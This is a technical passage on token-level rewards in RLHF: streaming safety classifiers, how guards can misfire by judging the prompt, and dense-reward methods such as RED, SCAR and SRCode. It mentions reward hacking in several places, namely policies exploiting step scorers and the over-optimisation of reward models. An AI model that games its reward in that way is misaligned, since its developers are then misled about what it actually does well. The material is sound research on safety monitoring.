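Penalizing a specific unsafe sentence requires a way to identify it. A few lines of code can compute an edit distance at any point in the response, but a safety score usually comes from a classifier, and most classifiers are trained on complete texts.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used such a classifier anyway in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, usually called Fine-Grained RLHF. They trained GPT-2 to continue snippets of web text without becoming abusive. Their reward came from Perspective, a Google service that gives a text a toxicity score $P$ between 0 and 1. After each sentence $y_j$, they scored everything written so far and rewarded the model with the fall in toxicity:

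$$r_j = P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j).$$

If the scores after four successive sentences are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, the third sentence gets a reward of −0.6, and the second and fourth get 0. This is potential-based shaping, so the total reward ranks the responses to a prompt exactly as a single score at the end would. Comparing the two methods therefore comes close to isolating the effect of where the reward is placed. The sentence-level version produced less toxic text and learned in fewer steps.

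The method requires one classifier call per sentence, but it catches only the harms the classifier was trained to detect. The support assistant's sentence with the phone number is polite, so Perspective's score would hardly change. For other harms, the obvious candidate is the reward model or safety classifier the developer already uses on finished responses.

### Why whole-response training fails on prefixes

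When people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, a reward model's training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns a difference in scores into a probability. Only the scores of finished responses appear in this loss. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a model which minimises it may therefore assign any value at all to a prefix. In their extreme example, the model gives 0 to every prefix and the entire score to the finished text. It fits the preferences perfectly and contains no information about where a response went wrong.

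The theorem concerns what the training permits. Real networks usually do better, since a network that recognises an insult in a finished response will often recognise it in an unfinished one, but they still perform much worse on unfinished responses. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers on complete responses and then ran them on every prefix in turn. They flagged a response once the classifier had judged $k$ prefixes harmful, and chose the best $k$ from 1 to 10 on separate data. The table gives the average of the $F_1$ scores for harmful and benign responses. Its last column shows the scores of a classifier they trained on individual tokens.

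| Base model | Complete response | Every prefix in turn | Trained on tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

Most of the loss came from false alarms. The largest model, run on prefixes, flagged 37% of the benign responses. A classifier that judges hundreds of prefixes has hundreds of chances to be wrong, and its training did not prepare it to judge incomplete sentences.

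Rashid and colleagues repair the reward model by applying the same loss to prefixes of every length $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w^{1:i}) - r(x, y_l^{1:i})\big).$$

Each prefix is labeled with the preference judgment for the full response it came from, so people don't have to compare unfinished responses, which they would find hard. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, $\sigma$ of the difference between two prefix scores is the probability that the full response from the first prefix is preferred to the one from the second. For example, if the first prefix scores 0.85 higher, its full response has about a 70% chance of being preferred.

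The repaired score is a forecast. The two harmless sentences before the leak get the losing label because the full response lost. Similar openings also appear in winning responses, so the labels should average out, but a long prefix rarely occurs twice and the model has to generalise from similar ones. The forecast also assumes that the response will continue like those in the preference data, but a policy that has learned not to leak will continue the same prefix differently. As with Q-values, a developer should reward the changes between scores rather than add up the scores.

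### Labels for individual tokens

Li and colleagues trained their classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, on FineHarm, a dataset they built. It contains about 29,000 prompts with responses, 12,837 of them harmful, and a label for every word. They first tried to find the harmful words by comparing the probabilities that an uncensored model and its safety-trained counterpart gave to each word, and separately by asking a strong language model to point them out. Neither method produced sensible labels when they checked by hand.

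One rule of thumb for labeling harmful words starts with a language model that labels each sentence. In a harmful sentence, the nouns, verbs and adjectives are labeled harmful and all other words harmless. About a third of the words in harmful responses get the harmful label. The rule is easy to apply, but in "Her number is 555 0142" it would label "number" harmful and the digits, which are the actual disclosure, harmless. The sentence labels are therefore a more reliable basis for a reward than the word labels derived from them.

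During training, the monitor predicts a label for each token and, from the last token, a label for the whole response. An extra loss term ties the two together. If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the predicted probability that the response is harmful and $c_{\text{tok}}$ the highest score of any token, the term is

$$-\log\big(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\, c_{\text{tok}}\big).$$

With $c_{\text{hol}} = 0.9$ and $c_{\text{tok}} = 0.2$, the bracketed expression is 0.28 and the loss is about 1.27. The loss thus penalizes the model for labeling a response harmful without labeling any token in it harmful. Removing this loss term lowered the average $F_1$ by 0.9 to 5.4 points.

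In use, the monitor stops a response once it labels $k$ tokens as harmful. It flagged harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and flagged more than 80% of these responses within the first 30% of their tokens. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

Li and colleagues also used the monitor to annotate training data for a method without explicit rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely relative to the reference model. The researchers multiplied each token's share of the rejected response's term by the monitor's harm score, so that the penalty fell mainly on harmful words. GPT-4.1 then rated the trained models from 1 to 10. Averaged over five kinds of harm, harmlessness rose from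 4.9 with ordinary DPO to 5.9 with the weights, while helpfulness fell from 5.61 to 5.42. Li and colleagues call this test preliminary. It includes no run with random or sentence-level weights, so it can't show that identifying harmful words caused the improvement.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes labels that take far more computation to produce. For each prefix of an unsafe response, several language models write continuations, and a classifier for complete responses judges the results. Models sometimes continue a harmless prefix with harmful text, so a language model also judges the prefix by itself, with instructions not to guess what follows. Unsafe text is taken to begin at the first token where at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial and the judge finds the prefix unsafe. That token and all later ones receive the response's label.

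With ten continuations per prefix, a 500-token response would need 5,000 continuations. The developer generates these only once, when building the dataset. The resulting classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, adds small output layers to a language model and scores each token without reprocessing the earlier ones. On English responses, its 4-billion-parameter version averages an $F_1$ of 81.8, slightly below the 83.7 of the version that classifies the complete response.

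### Guards that judge the prompt

A classifier can do fairly well on tests like these without reading the response. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found this fault in their own streaming classifier, or *guard*. They built 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard correctly flagged only the harmful response in just 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both responses in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and only the safe response in none. A guard that read the responses badly would sometimes have flagged only the safe one, so this guard must have been relying on the prompt, which both responses shared. On the harmful responses, its first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began.

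The fault comes from the training data. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses, 97.8% were harmful from the first token, as is natural when a model complies at once, so the guard never had to learn to detect when harm starts.

A classifier could take the same shortcut on FineHarm, where all but 160 of the harmful responses answer harmful prompts. A rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would catch 98.8% of the harmful responses and clear 62.5% of the benign ones. The 7-billion-parameter classifier that Li and colleagues ran on prefixes caught 98.4% and cleared 63.2%. The match may be a coincidence, but I would expect similar figures from a classifier that reacts to the prompt or to opening words that echo it. Their token-trained monitor cleared 97.7% of benign responses, so it must have used the response, although many benign answers to harmful prompts are probably refusals, which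 are easy to recognise.

A guard that judges the prompt instead of the response can make the safety reward useless in training. It gives every response in a GRPO group the same penalty, and subtracting the group's mean removes that penalty. With a less precise baseline, the guard would do harm, because it would penalise a careful refusal as much as instructions for a bomb. A developer can check for this fault before training with a few hundred matched pairs.

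Lenin and colleagues corrected the guard with 106,043 new responses, about half of them unsafe. Three of their attempts show what such data require:

- When they relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts, false alarms halved but recall fell by 17 points. The guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe.
- When different models wrote the safe and unsafe responses, accuracy on matched pairs rose to 88%, but the average $F_1$ on six public tests improved by only 0.16 points. They suspect that the guard partly learned to tell the writers apart.
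- In the final data, one model wrote both members of each pair. In about half the unsafe responses, it wrote a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately, so the point where harm began was known exactly.

The released guard averages the weights of the original and corrected models. Its $F_1$ on the six tests is 83.6, up from 72.8. The gain elsewhere is probably smaller, because the developers drew the corrective examples from errors on those same tests, though they kept the test items out of training. The guard still misses 19.5% of harmful responses overall and 30.1% on WildGuardTest, a widely used set with many adversarial prompts.

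Averaging the two models also made the guard worse at timing. In an earlier round, the corrected model alone had a recall of 72.6% on harm that began mid-response, compared with 47.6% for the average. The average had the higher $F_1$ on the public tests, 81.0 compared with 76.3, and a guard that interrupts users needs the higher $F_1$. The corrected model may be the better choice for placing a reward, since a separate judge can decide whether the finished response was harmful.

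### Harm already written and harm to come

Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". It may continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. The text so far contains nothing harmful, so a score for harm already written should be 0. If six in ten continuations would be harmful, a score for harm to come should be 0.6.

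Only the score for harm already written can serve directly as a penalty. Using a forecast of harm to come would penalise the model for approaching a sensitive topic even if it then handled the topic well, and the model could avoid that penalty most easily by refusing. The forecast, which a safety critic estimates, belongs in a baseline or a potential. The Qwen Team's labelling procedure uses continuations to measure harm to come and a judge to measure harm already written. Because the team required both to indicate harm, it trained a classifier of harm already written.

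Classifiers that read the model's internal states can do either job. PGuard's developers did not check whether any harm had appeared when its early flags came up. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, did check. They compared three classifiers on text for the small model Qwen3-0.6B:

- Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model of the same size
- SingProbe, a small network that reads the generator's internal states from three of its layers
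- ToRA, their own method, which runs the upper half of the generator a second time with small trained adjustments and reuses its stored calculations

They set each classifier's threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of safe responses.

| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses detected | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| First flag inside the unsafe passage | 77.1% | 61.5% | 75.6% |
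| Median delay after harm begins | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Added time per token | 86% | 1.6% | 3.5% |

ToRA's highest score had a median of 0.002 before the unsafe passage began and 0.984 afterwards. Although ToRA reads internal states, it hardly predicts unsafe text in advance, because it was trained with every token before the onset labelled as safe. What a classifier measures therefore depends more on its training labels than on the source of its input.

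Whether ToRA works on prefixes also depends on its training labels. When trained only on the final tokens of prompts and responses, it detected 19.9% of unsafe responses at the same false-alarm limit. With labels at 128 further positions in each response, it detected 83.5%. The usual test on complete responses would not have shown this difference, because $F_1$ there stayed near 81.5. In a single pilot run without labels for where harm began, ToRA detected 85.0% but with a median delay of 25 tokens, so the precise labels mainly made detection faster. Those labels came from Qwen3Guard-Stream, and ToRA will have inherited some of that model's mistakes.

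The added time matters when serving users but much less in training, where a developer can score a finished response in one pass because these classifiers compute each token's score only from the text up to that point. The problem in training is that every update changes the internal states the classifier was trained on. One way to avoid this is to attach the classifier to the frozen reference model. That model already processes every response to compute the drift penalty, so a small classifier on its internal states would add almost no computation.

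### Where to put the penalty when a flag comes late

Nobody can measure the delay to the exact token, because people don't agree on which token made a response harmful. The Qwen Team therefore asked annotators to mark the first unsafe sentence and dropped the responses on which they disagreed. In the remaining 813, the classifier's first flag fell inside that sentence 86% of the time. Responses that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the classifier detected the harm within 128 tokens in only 66.8% of 569 such responses. When Zibakhsh and colleagues set a stricter threshold that allowed false alarms on only 1% of safe responses, Qwen3Guard-Stream's median delay rose from 7 tokens to 17.

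If $\lambda = 1$ or the critic has already learned to recognise the harm, a late penalty only adds noise. Otherwise, a longer delay also reduces the share of the penalty that the harmful token receives. With $\lambda = 0.95$, that share is 77% after a delay of 5 tokens, 42% after 17 and about 0.1% after 128.

An early flag, like those of the uncorrected HaloGuard, is worse because the penalty then misses the harmful passage entirely. When the position is uncertain, it is therefore better to place the penalty too late than too early. A sensible default is to move it to the end of the flagged sentence. This corrects flags that came a few tokens too soon, and the sentence is the smallest unit on which the annotators could agree.

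In training, the developer can often avoid the problem by labelling the response after it is finished. A language model can read the whole response and quote the first passage that makes it harmful, and a simple text search then finds where that passage ends. Lenin and colleagues labelled their original data this way and left out responses on which two judges disagreed. This method takes one or two calls to a large model for every unsafe response.

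A developer can also combine a fast, unreliable classifier with a slow, reliable judge by setting the potential to minus the classifier's score. If the score jumps from 0 to 0.9 at the third sentence and stays there, the model receives −0.9 at that sentence. The judge then reads the finished response. If it confirms the harm, the last token gets −0.1, for a total of −1. If it finds no harm, the last token gets +0.9, for a total of 0. The classifier affects the timing of the penalty, but the total depends only on the judge's verdict, so a false alarm adds noise to the training without teaching the model to avoid harmless text.

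### SRCode: token rewards for secure code

Security flaws in programs are a natural test for token-level rewards, since a single missing comparison can make a program exploitable. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, trained models on such rewards with a method called SRCode. A much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, acts as a teacher. It reads each finished program, marks the tokens that belong to secure constructs, such as a check that an array index is in range, and reports whether the program contains a known type of vulnerability. Token $j$ of a program with $L$ tokens then receives

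$$r_j = r^{\text{RM}}_j \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{token } j \text{ is marked secure}] \;+\; \frac{r_{\text{global}}}{L}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the program is vulnerable}],$$

where $r^{\text{RM}}_j$ comes from an ordinary reward model, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and $r_{\text{global}}$ is a negative number that depends on how many flaws there are and how serious they are.

Only the bonus has an exact location. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty evenly across the tokens because a vulnerability is usually an omission, such as a missing check or a resource that is never released, and can't be traced to a particular token. They expect this to give all tokens advantages of similar sign and size.

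Spreading a safety penalty evenly over a program's tokens places most of it too early. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, the first token's reward-to-go includes the whole penalty, while the last token's includes only its own share. If a 400-token program makes an unsafe copy at token 380, the tokens responsible receive about 5% of the penalty. A lower $\lambda$ evens out the amounts but makes them all small. At $\lambda = 0.95$, each token away from the end receives roughly 20 tokens' worth, which is again 5%. Whether a check is missing can be settled only once the program is finished. Applying the whole penalty at the last token, with $\lambda = 1$, would give every token the full amount.

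The bonus has a different weakness, because nothing cancels it at the end. A program that checks the same index three times earns more than one that checks it once. Quan and colleagues also cap the penalty at 0.2. If the cap applies to the whole program, one secure token offsets the largest possible penalty. They don't report any padding with repeated checks, and general programming ability did not suffer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 65.9% to 69.5% on HumanEval Pro, a test of ordinary coding, and stayed at 64.8% on the similar MBPP Pro.

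The model was first trained by supervised fine-tuning on examples of finding and repairing vulnerabilities, then with PPO to write secure code. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with parts of the method removed. CWEval counts a C or C++ program as a success only if it both works and is secure, while the other two tests check only for vulnerabilities.

| Fine-tuning | PPO | Token rewards | CWEval C/C++ (%) | CodeLMSec (%) | CyberSecEval (%) |
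|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 28.9 | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| No | Yes | No | 26.9 | 84.5 | 65.8 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 34.6 | 86.7 | 67.3 |
| Yes | No | No | 32.7 | 85.9 | 68.8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 30.8 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 38.5 | 88.7 | 74.8 |

In the main comparison on CWEval, SRCode scores 38.5% and ordinary PPO scores 26.9%, but the ordinary PPO model was not fine-tuned. Token rewards add 7.7 points with or without fine-tuning, so they account for about two-thirds of the 11.6-point gap, and fine-tuning accounts for the rest. On the other two tests, token rewards add 4.8 and 8.0 points after fine-tuning but only 2.2 and 1.5 without it. When applied after fine-tuning, ordinary PPO lowered all three scores, while PPO with token rewards raised them.

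In one example, the models had to write code that reads an array index from a text string and returns −1 if the index is invalid, without ever ending the program. The model trained with ordinary PPO wrote the right checks, but its code responded to an invalid index by printing an error and calling `exit()`, which would let an attacker shut the program down with one bad input. The SRCode model wrote the same checks, and its code returned −1 as required.

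Every score in the CWEval column is a multiple of 1/52, which suggests that the test has only 52 C and C++ tasks. If so, the 7.7 points correspond to four tasks and the whole gap to six. The consistent direction across three tests is better evidence than the size of any one difference.

It is unknown how much of the 7.7-point gain is due to the placement of the rewards, because the runs without token rewards also lacked the teacher. The model trained with ordinary PPO received no feedback on its code from the 480-billion-parameter teacher. Some of the gain would probably remain if the teacher's bonuses and penalty were added together and applied at the last token, but Quan and colleagues did not report such a run.

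## Using a quality score that arrives at the end

The support assistant's quality score is available only after the fifth sentence. The developer can leave the score at the last token, split it among earlier tokens, or collect new judgements of the intermediate steps. Splitting the score may help the model learn faster, but it doesn't correct a wrong score.

### When the final score is enough

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, learned mathematics and programming mainly from rewards for correct final results. Its developers had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for setting them aside. First, general reasoning has no obvious unit to treat as a step. Second, steps are hard to judge, because model-generated labels may be poor and human labels cost too much to collect at scale. Third, a policy trained against a learned step scorer exploits its errors,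 so the developer has to keep retraining the scorer. The developers based these reasons on their experience and published no controlled comparison.

Later work supports the worry about exploitation. Every PURE run that used process scores alone ended in reward hacking, and in *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), process scores rose during training while the share of correct answers hardly changed. But *VeriGate* also measures how often a final check provides no reward signal. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability 0.05, all eight answers in a GRPO group fail with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%, and the group provides no signal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed every attempt on 41.7% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 79.2% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. A full pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

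A developer can therefore sample a few groups before training and count the prompts with mixed results. If most prompts have mixed results, a final score is probably enough, as it was on Clay and colleagues' AIME problem once the model could solve it fairly often.

A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so checking whether the scores in a group differ doesn't show whether the signal is useful. The difference may be mostly noise. In a group of two, normalization turns scores of 0.41 and 0.43 into advantages of −1 and +1, just as it would scores of 0 and 1. The larger weakness is that every token in the response receives the same credit, which most methods for splitting the score try to fix.

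### RED and the prefix score as a baseline

A reward model can produce a number at every token, although developers normally read only the last one. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the others too. They run the reward model over the finished response, read its score after each token, and reward the token with the change:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the score after each of five sentences is 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8.

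| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the text so far | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Share | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reward-to-go with the score at the end | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reward-to-go with RED | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The shares add up to 0.8 if the reward model scores the prompt alone at zero. If it scores the prompt at 0.1, the first share is 0.1 and the total is 0.7. Every response to that prompt loses the same 0.1. Splitting the score this way is the potential-based shaping that Fine-Grained RLHF applied to toxicity, with the reward model's prefix score as the potential.

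The last row shows how the shares affect the update. With RED, a token's reward-to-go is the final score minus the score of the prefix before it:

$$G_t = R(x, y) - R(x, y_{<t}).$$

The subtracted term depends only on the prefix, so it is a baseline and can only change the noise in the gradient estimate. Li and colleagues also let the developer mix the shares with the original terminal reward, in proportions $\beta_c$ and $1-\beta_c$. The reward-to-go then becomes $R(x,y) - \beta_c R(x, y_{<t})$, so changing $\beta_c$ only scales the baseline.

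RED therefore adds no new judgement of quality. If the reward model scores a flattering answer too highly, the answer's shares add up to that inflated score. A negative share also need not discourage a sentence. The third sentence lowered the score by 0.4, but its reward-to-go is still 0.3 because later sentences more than made up the loss.

The baseline removes more noise when the score of an unfinished response is a better predictor of the final score. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, doubts that it predicts well, for the same reason that safety classifiers trained on complete responses do badly on prefixes. Inaccurate prefix scores only add noise at $\lambda = 1$, but at lower settings they can bias the training signal. For example, with $\lambda = 0$ and a critic that still predicts zero everywhere, the third sentence receives −0.4,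 and the model learns to avoid it even if the fourth sentence depended on it.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of errors by adding random noise to every share and correcting the total at the last token. RED still did better than a terminal reward when the noise was as large as the spread of the shares. After the correction, the noise in a token's reward-to-go is minus the sum of the noise on earlier tokens, which that token cannot influence. The noise therefore acts as a random baseline and averages out, which makes the test gentler than it seems. A reward model that consistently underrates unfinished explanations makes a different kind of error, which may not average out at lower settings of $\lambda$.

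### Shares that depend on later text

Attention-Based Credit (ABC), which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the score among the tokens in proportion to the attention weights in the reward model's last layer. These weights indicate how strongly the model draws on each token when it produces the score. They add up to one, so the shares add up to the score. No weight is negative, so a harmful phrase in a good answer still gets a positive share. In one film review, ABC gave much of the credit to the final full stop.

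That example comes from Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, who use *Shapley values* instead. These come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players according to what each contributes. The players here are $N$ pieces of the response, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when only the pieces in $S$ remain and blanks replace the rest. Piece $i$ receives

$$\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

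which is the average change in the score when the piece joins, over all orders in which the pieces could join. If an answer of two sentences scores 0.8, the first alone 0.2 and the second alone 0.4, the first sentence contributes 0.2 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so it gets 0.3. The second gets 0.5. The shares again add up to 0.8, and they can be negative. In the film review, "moving" received +4.0, and the phrase "disturbing to sit through" lowered the total.

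Twenty pieces have about a million subsets, so Cao and colleagues group the pieces and approximate their Shapley values with a number of reward-model calls that grows with the square of $N$. The pieces are single tokens in very short responses, phrases from a grammatical parser in longer ones, and whole sentences in the longest. The method needs a reward model that can score text with gaps, so a check of the final answer won't work as the reward. Zhang, who co-wrote the SCAR paper, presents Shapley values as a fix for inaccurate prefix scores, but a response with gaps is probably at least as unfamiliar to a reward model as an unfinished one.

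Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged, and this holds when each token's update uses the total reward. The usual update, however, leaves out the rewards given to earlier tokens. That is harmless only if the text so far already determines those rewards, and SCAR's rewards are Shapley values, which depend on the complete response.

Suppose the support assistant has explained a setting in its first sentence. It can now apply the explanation to the customer's problem or offer a separate tip. The explanation and its application each score 0 alone, but the two together score 1. The tip scores 0.7 with or without the explanation.

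| Second sentence | Total | Shapley shares | RED shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| Tip | 0.7 | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 0.7 |

The second sentence's reward-to-go is its own share. With Shapley shares, the tip receives more than the application, so the model learns the worse answer even though every total is correct. RED ranks the two correctly. An even mixture of Shapley shares and the terminal reward, which SCAR allows, also ranks them correctly because it gives the application 0.75. ABC has the same weakness as Shapley shares, since its attention weights also come from the finished response. SCAR's test results suggest that the bias is often tolerable, but a developer who uses such shares has reason to keep part of the reward at the end.

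### Token rewards from preference training

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, take their token rewards from a second language model. They train it with DPO, then reward each token according to how much more likely it is under that model than under the reference model. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), uses

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R_{\text{RM}}(x,y).$$

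The middle term is the usual drift penalty. If DPO had found the exact optimum of the drift-penalised objective, the first term would equal the token's advantage under that optimum. The sum of the first term over the response would then equal the true reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Each token's reward depends only on the prefix and the token itself, so RTO avoids the problem with later text.

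RTO changes the reward model's total by adding the likelihood ratios to it, so the sum combines two estimates of what people prefer, one from the reward model and one from DPO. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ and the developer removes the final score, the rewards for the whole response add up to $-\beta_1 \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{dpo}})$, so the best policy is the DPO model. To learn anything beyond that model, the policy needs the final score or a larger $\beta_1$. Zhong and colleagues add that the final score helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

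They also prove that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of responses a learner has to try. With two possible tokens at each of ten positions, a learner with only final scores may have to try all 1,024 responses. A learner with token rewards has to try at most eight if an ideal model gives some response a probability of at least 1/4. But the token rewards in the proof are the ideal model's own log-probabilities, and no way of splitting a final score among the tokens would reveal those.

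### Weights on the response's advantage

Two methods from 2026 keep the sign of a response's advantage but change how much of it each token receives. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first divides the score among sentences. It replaces each sentence with several variants and records how the final score changes to estimate that sentence's influence. A bargaining formula turns the estimates into positive numbers $u_i$, and sentence $i$ gets the fraction $u_i / \sum_j u_j$ of the score. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. If the network's outputs for three tokens are 1, 1 and 4, a sentence share of 0.3 becomes 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2.

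In theory, the shares add up to the score. In the implementation, they multiply PPO's advantage, which the researchers also clip, so the total holds only roughly. Because every $u_i$ is positive, a wrong sentence in a good answer still gets credit, as with ABC. The token network learns together with the policy. If it minimises the policy's loss as written, the easiest way to do so in a rewarded sentence is to favour tokens to which the policy already gives a probability near one, where the policy has the least left to learn. The clipping limits this effect.

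Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, work with GRPO. Their method, DATC, asks of each token whether making it more likely would raise the reward model's score. One backward pass through the frozen reward model estimates how the score would respond to a small change at each position. DATC combines this with the policy's probabilities into a number $d_t$, which is positive if making the chosen token more likely should raise the score. It then replaces the shared advantage $A$ with

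$$\tilde A_t = A\, w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t(A d_t/\tau),$$

where $\tau$ controls how unevenly the weights fall. They average 1 over the $T$ tokens of the response, and in the experiments none exceeds a cap, usually 4.

If three tokens have $d_t$ of 0, 0 and 1, and $\tau = 1$, they receive 0.64, 0.64 and 1.73 in a good response with $A = 1$. In a bad response with $A = -1$, they receive −1.27, −1.27 and −0.47, so the useful token still becomes less likely, but more slowly than the other two. $d_t$ also depends on how certain the policy is. If two candidate tokens differ by 2 in estimated reward and the policy gives each a probability of one half, $d_t$ for the better one is 0.5. If the policy already gives the better one a probability of 99%, $d_t$ falls to 0.0004.

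DATC requires a reward model that uses the same tokenizer as the policy, and it added 5.7–9.1% to GPU time. Its estimates hold only for small changes, and replacing one word with another is not always a small change in meaning.

### Results against a terminal reward

| Method | Does it keep the total? | Result against a terminal reward |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Yes, minus the prompt's score | Wins minus losses up by 13–37 points in three comparisons with PPO, almost unchanged in three |
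| ABC | Yes | Lower reward-model scores than PPO on question answering with LLaMA-7B and LLaMA3-8B |
| SCAR | Yes | Preferred to PPO in 61.2% of pairs of summaries and 56.3% of pairs of answers |
| RTO | No | AlpacaEval 2: 27.0%, PPO 19.5%. Arena-Hard: 20.3%, PPO 16.2% |
| S2T-RLHF | Yes, before clipping | About 53% wins and 36.5% losses against PPO |
| DATC | It keeps the average advantage | AlpacaEval win rates of 49.6, 73.7, 12.6 and 27.1%, GRPO 37.4, 72.8, 9.7 and 21.6% |

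A language model judged all these comparisons except ABC's. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are standard sets of user requests on which the judge compares a model's answers with reference answers.

In the evaluation of RED, GPT-4 compared each trained model with its starting point on question answering and summarisation. On question answering with LLaMA-7B, wins exceeded losses by 39 points for RED and 2 for ordinary PPO. The margins were 13 and 12.5 with LLaMA3-8B, and 5 and 6.5 with Qwen2.5-7B. The reward model's score was higher with RED every time. RED clearly helps a policy raise that score, but GPT-4's comparisons showed no benefit in question answering for the newer models.

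One control in SCAR's tests gives every token an equal share of the reward. This split contains no information about which tokens mattered, but it still beat the terminal reward on film reviews (7.73 to 6.86) and slightly on summaries (1.68 to 1.60). It did worse on instructions (6.17 to 6.93). With Shapley values, Cao and colleagues reached 9.27 on film reviews, 4.35 on summaries and 7.31 on instructions, so most of SCAR's gain on summaries must come from something other than rewarding tokens before the end. The summary score nearly tripled, but the judge preferred SCAR's summaries in only 61% of pairs, which suggests that part of the rise was over-optimisation of the reward model.

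The cause of RTO's lead over PPO is harder to identify. The PPO baseline used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, while RTO combined a 1-billion-parameter reward model with the DPO model. Zhong and colleagues also report that RTO matched PPO with an eighth of the data, but two sources of preference information may work better than one wherever in the text the developer applies them.

The evidence for DATC is clear in three of its four settings. In the fourth, with the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, DATC leads by 0.9 points on AlpacaEval, less than the standard deviation of 1.6 across its three runs.

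Almost every method beats the alternatives in its developers' tests and does less well in a rival's. Hu and colleagues combined RED with GRPO on Qwen3-14B-Base and measured an AlpacaEval win rate of 13.2%, compared with 37.4% for plain GRPO. This may be because GRPO has no critic to offset bad prefix scores. If the adaptation credits each token only with its own share, it is equivalent to the $\lambda = 0$ case, in which RED's token rewards are misleading. Developers should therefore test the terminal-reward version on the same model and reward model before adopting any of these methods.

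### Whether single tokens mean enough to score

Chen and colleagues argue that developers have divided the final score too finely. People judge whether a sentence makes a correct claim or an appropriate refusal, but a single token often has no meaning for them to have a preference about. Dividing one noisy score among hundreds of tokens therefore creates distinctions that were not in the preference data. MA-RLHF, a method from 2024, avoids some of this problem by treating several tokens as one action.

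Their experiments with Gemma-2-9B give partial support. At high learning rates, runs that reweighted only tokens were more likely to become unstable early, while runs that reweighted only sentences stayed steady. In the first half of training, the sentence version also earned more reward for the same drift from the reference model, but the token version later overtook it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method beat the sentence version by 54.5% to 35.4% and the token version by only about 49% to 42%. With a reward model as the judge, the full method still won, but the sentence version came closer to it than the token version did, losing by 5 points rather than 9. These results support combining the two levels more than preferring sentences.

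The argument also confuses what a token means by itself with how choosing it affects the response. Only the effect of the choice matters for reinforcement learning. The word "not" means little by itself, but after "This medicine is", the choice between "not" and "safe" may determine the whole answer.

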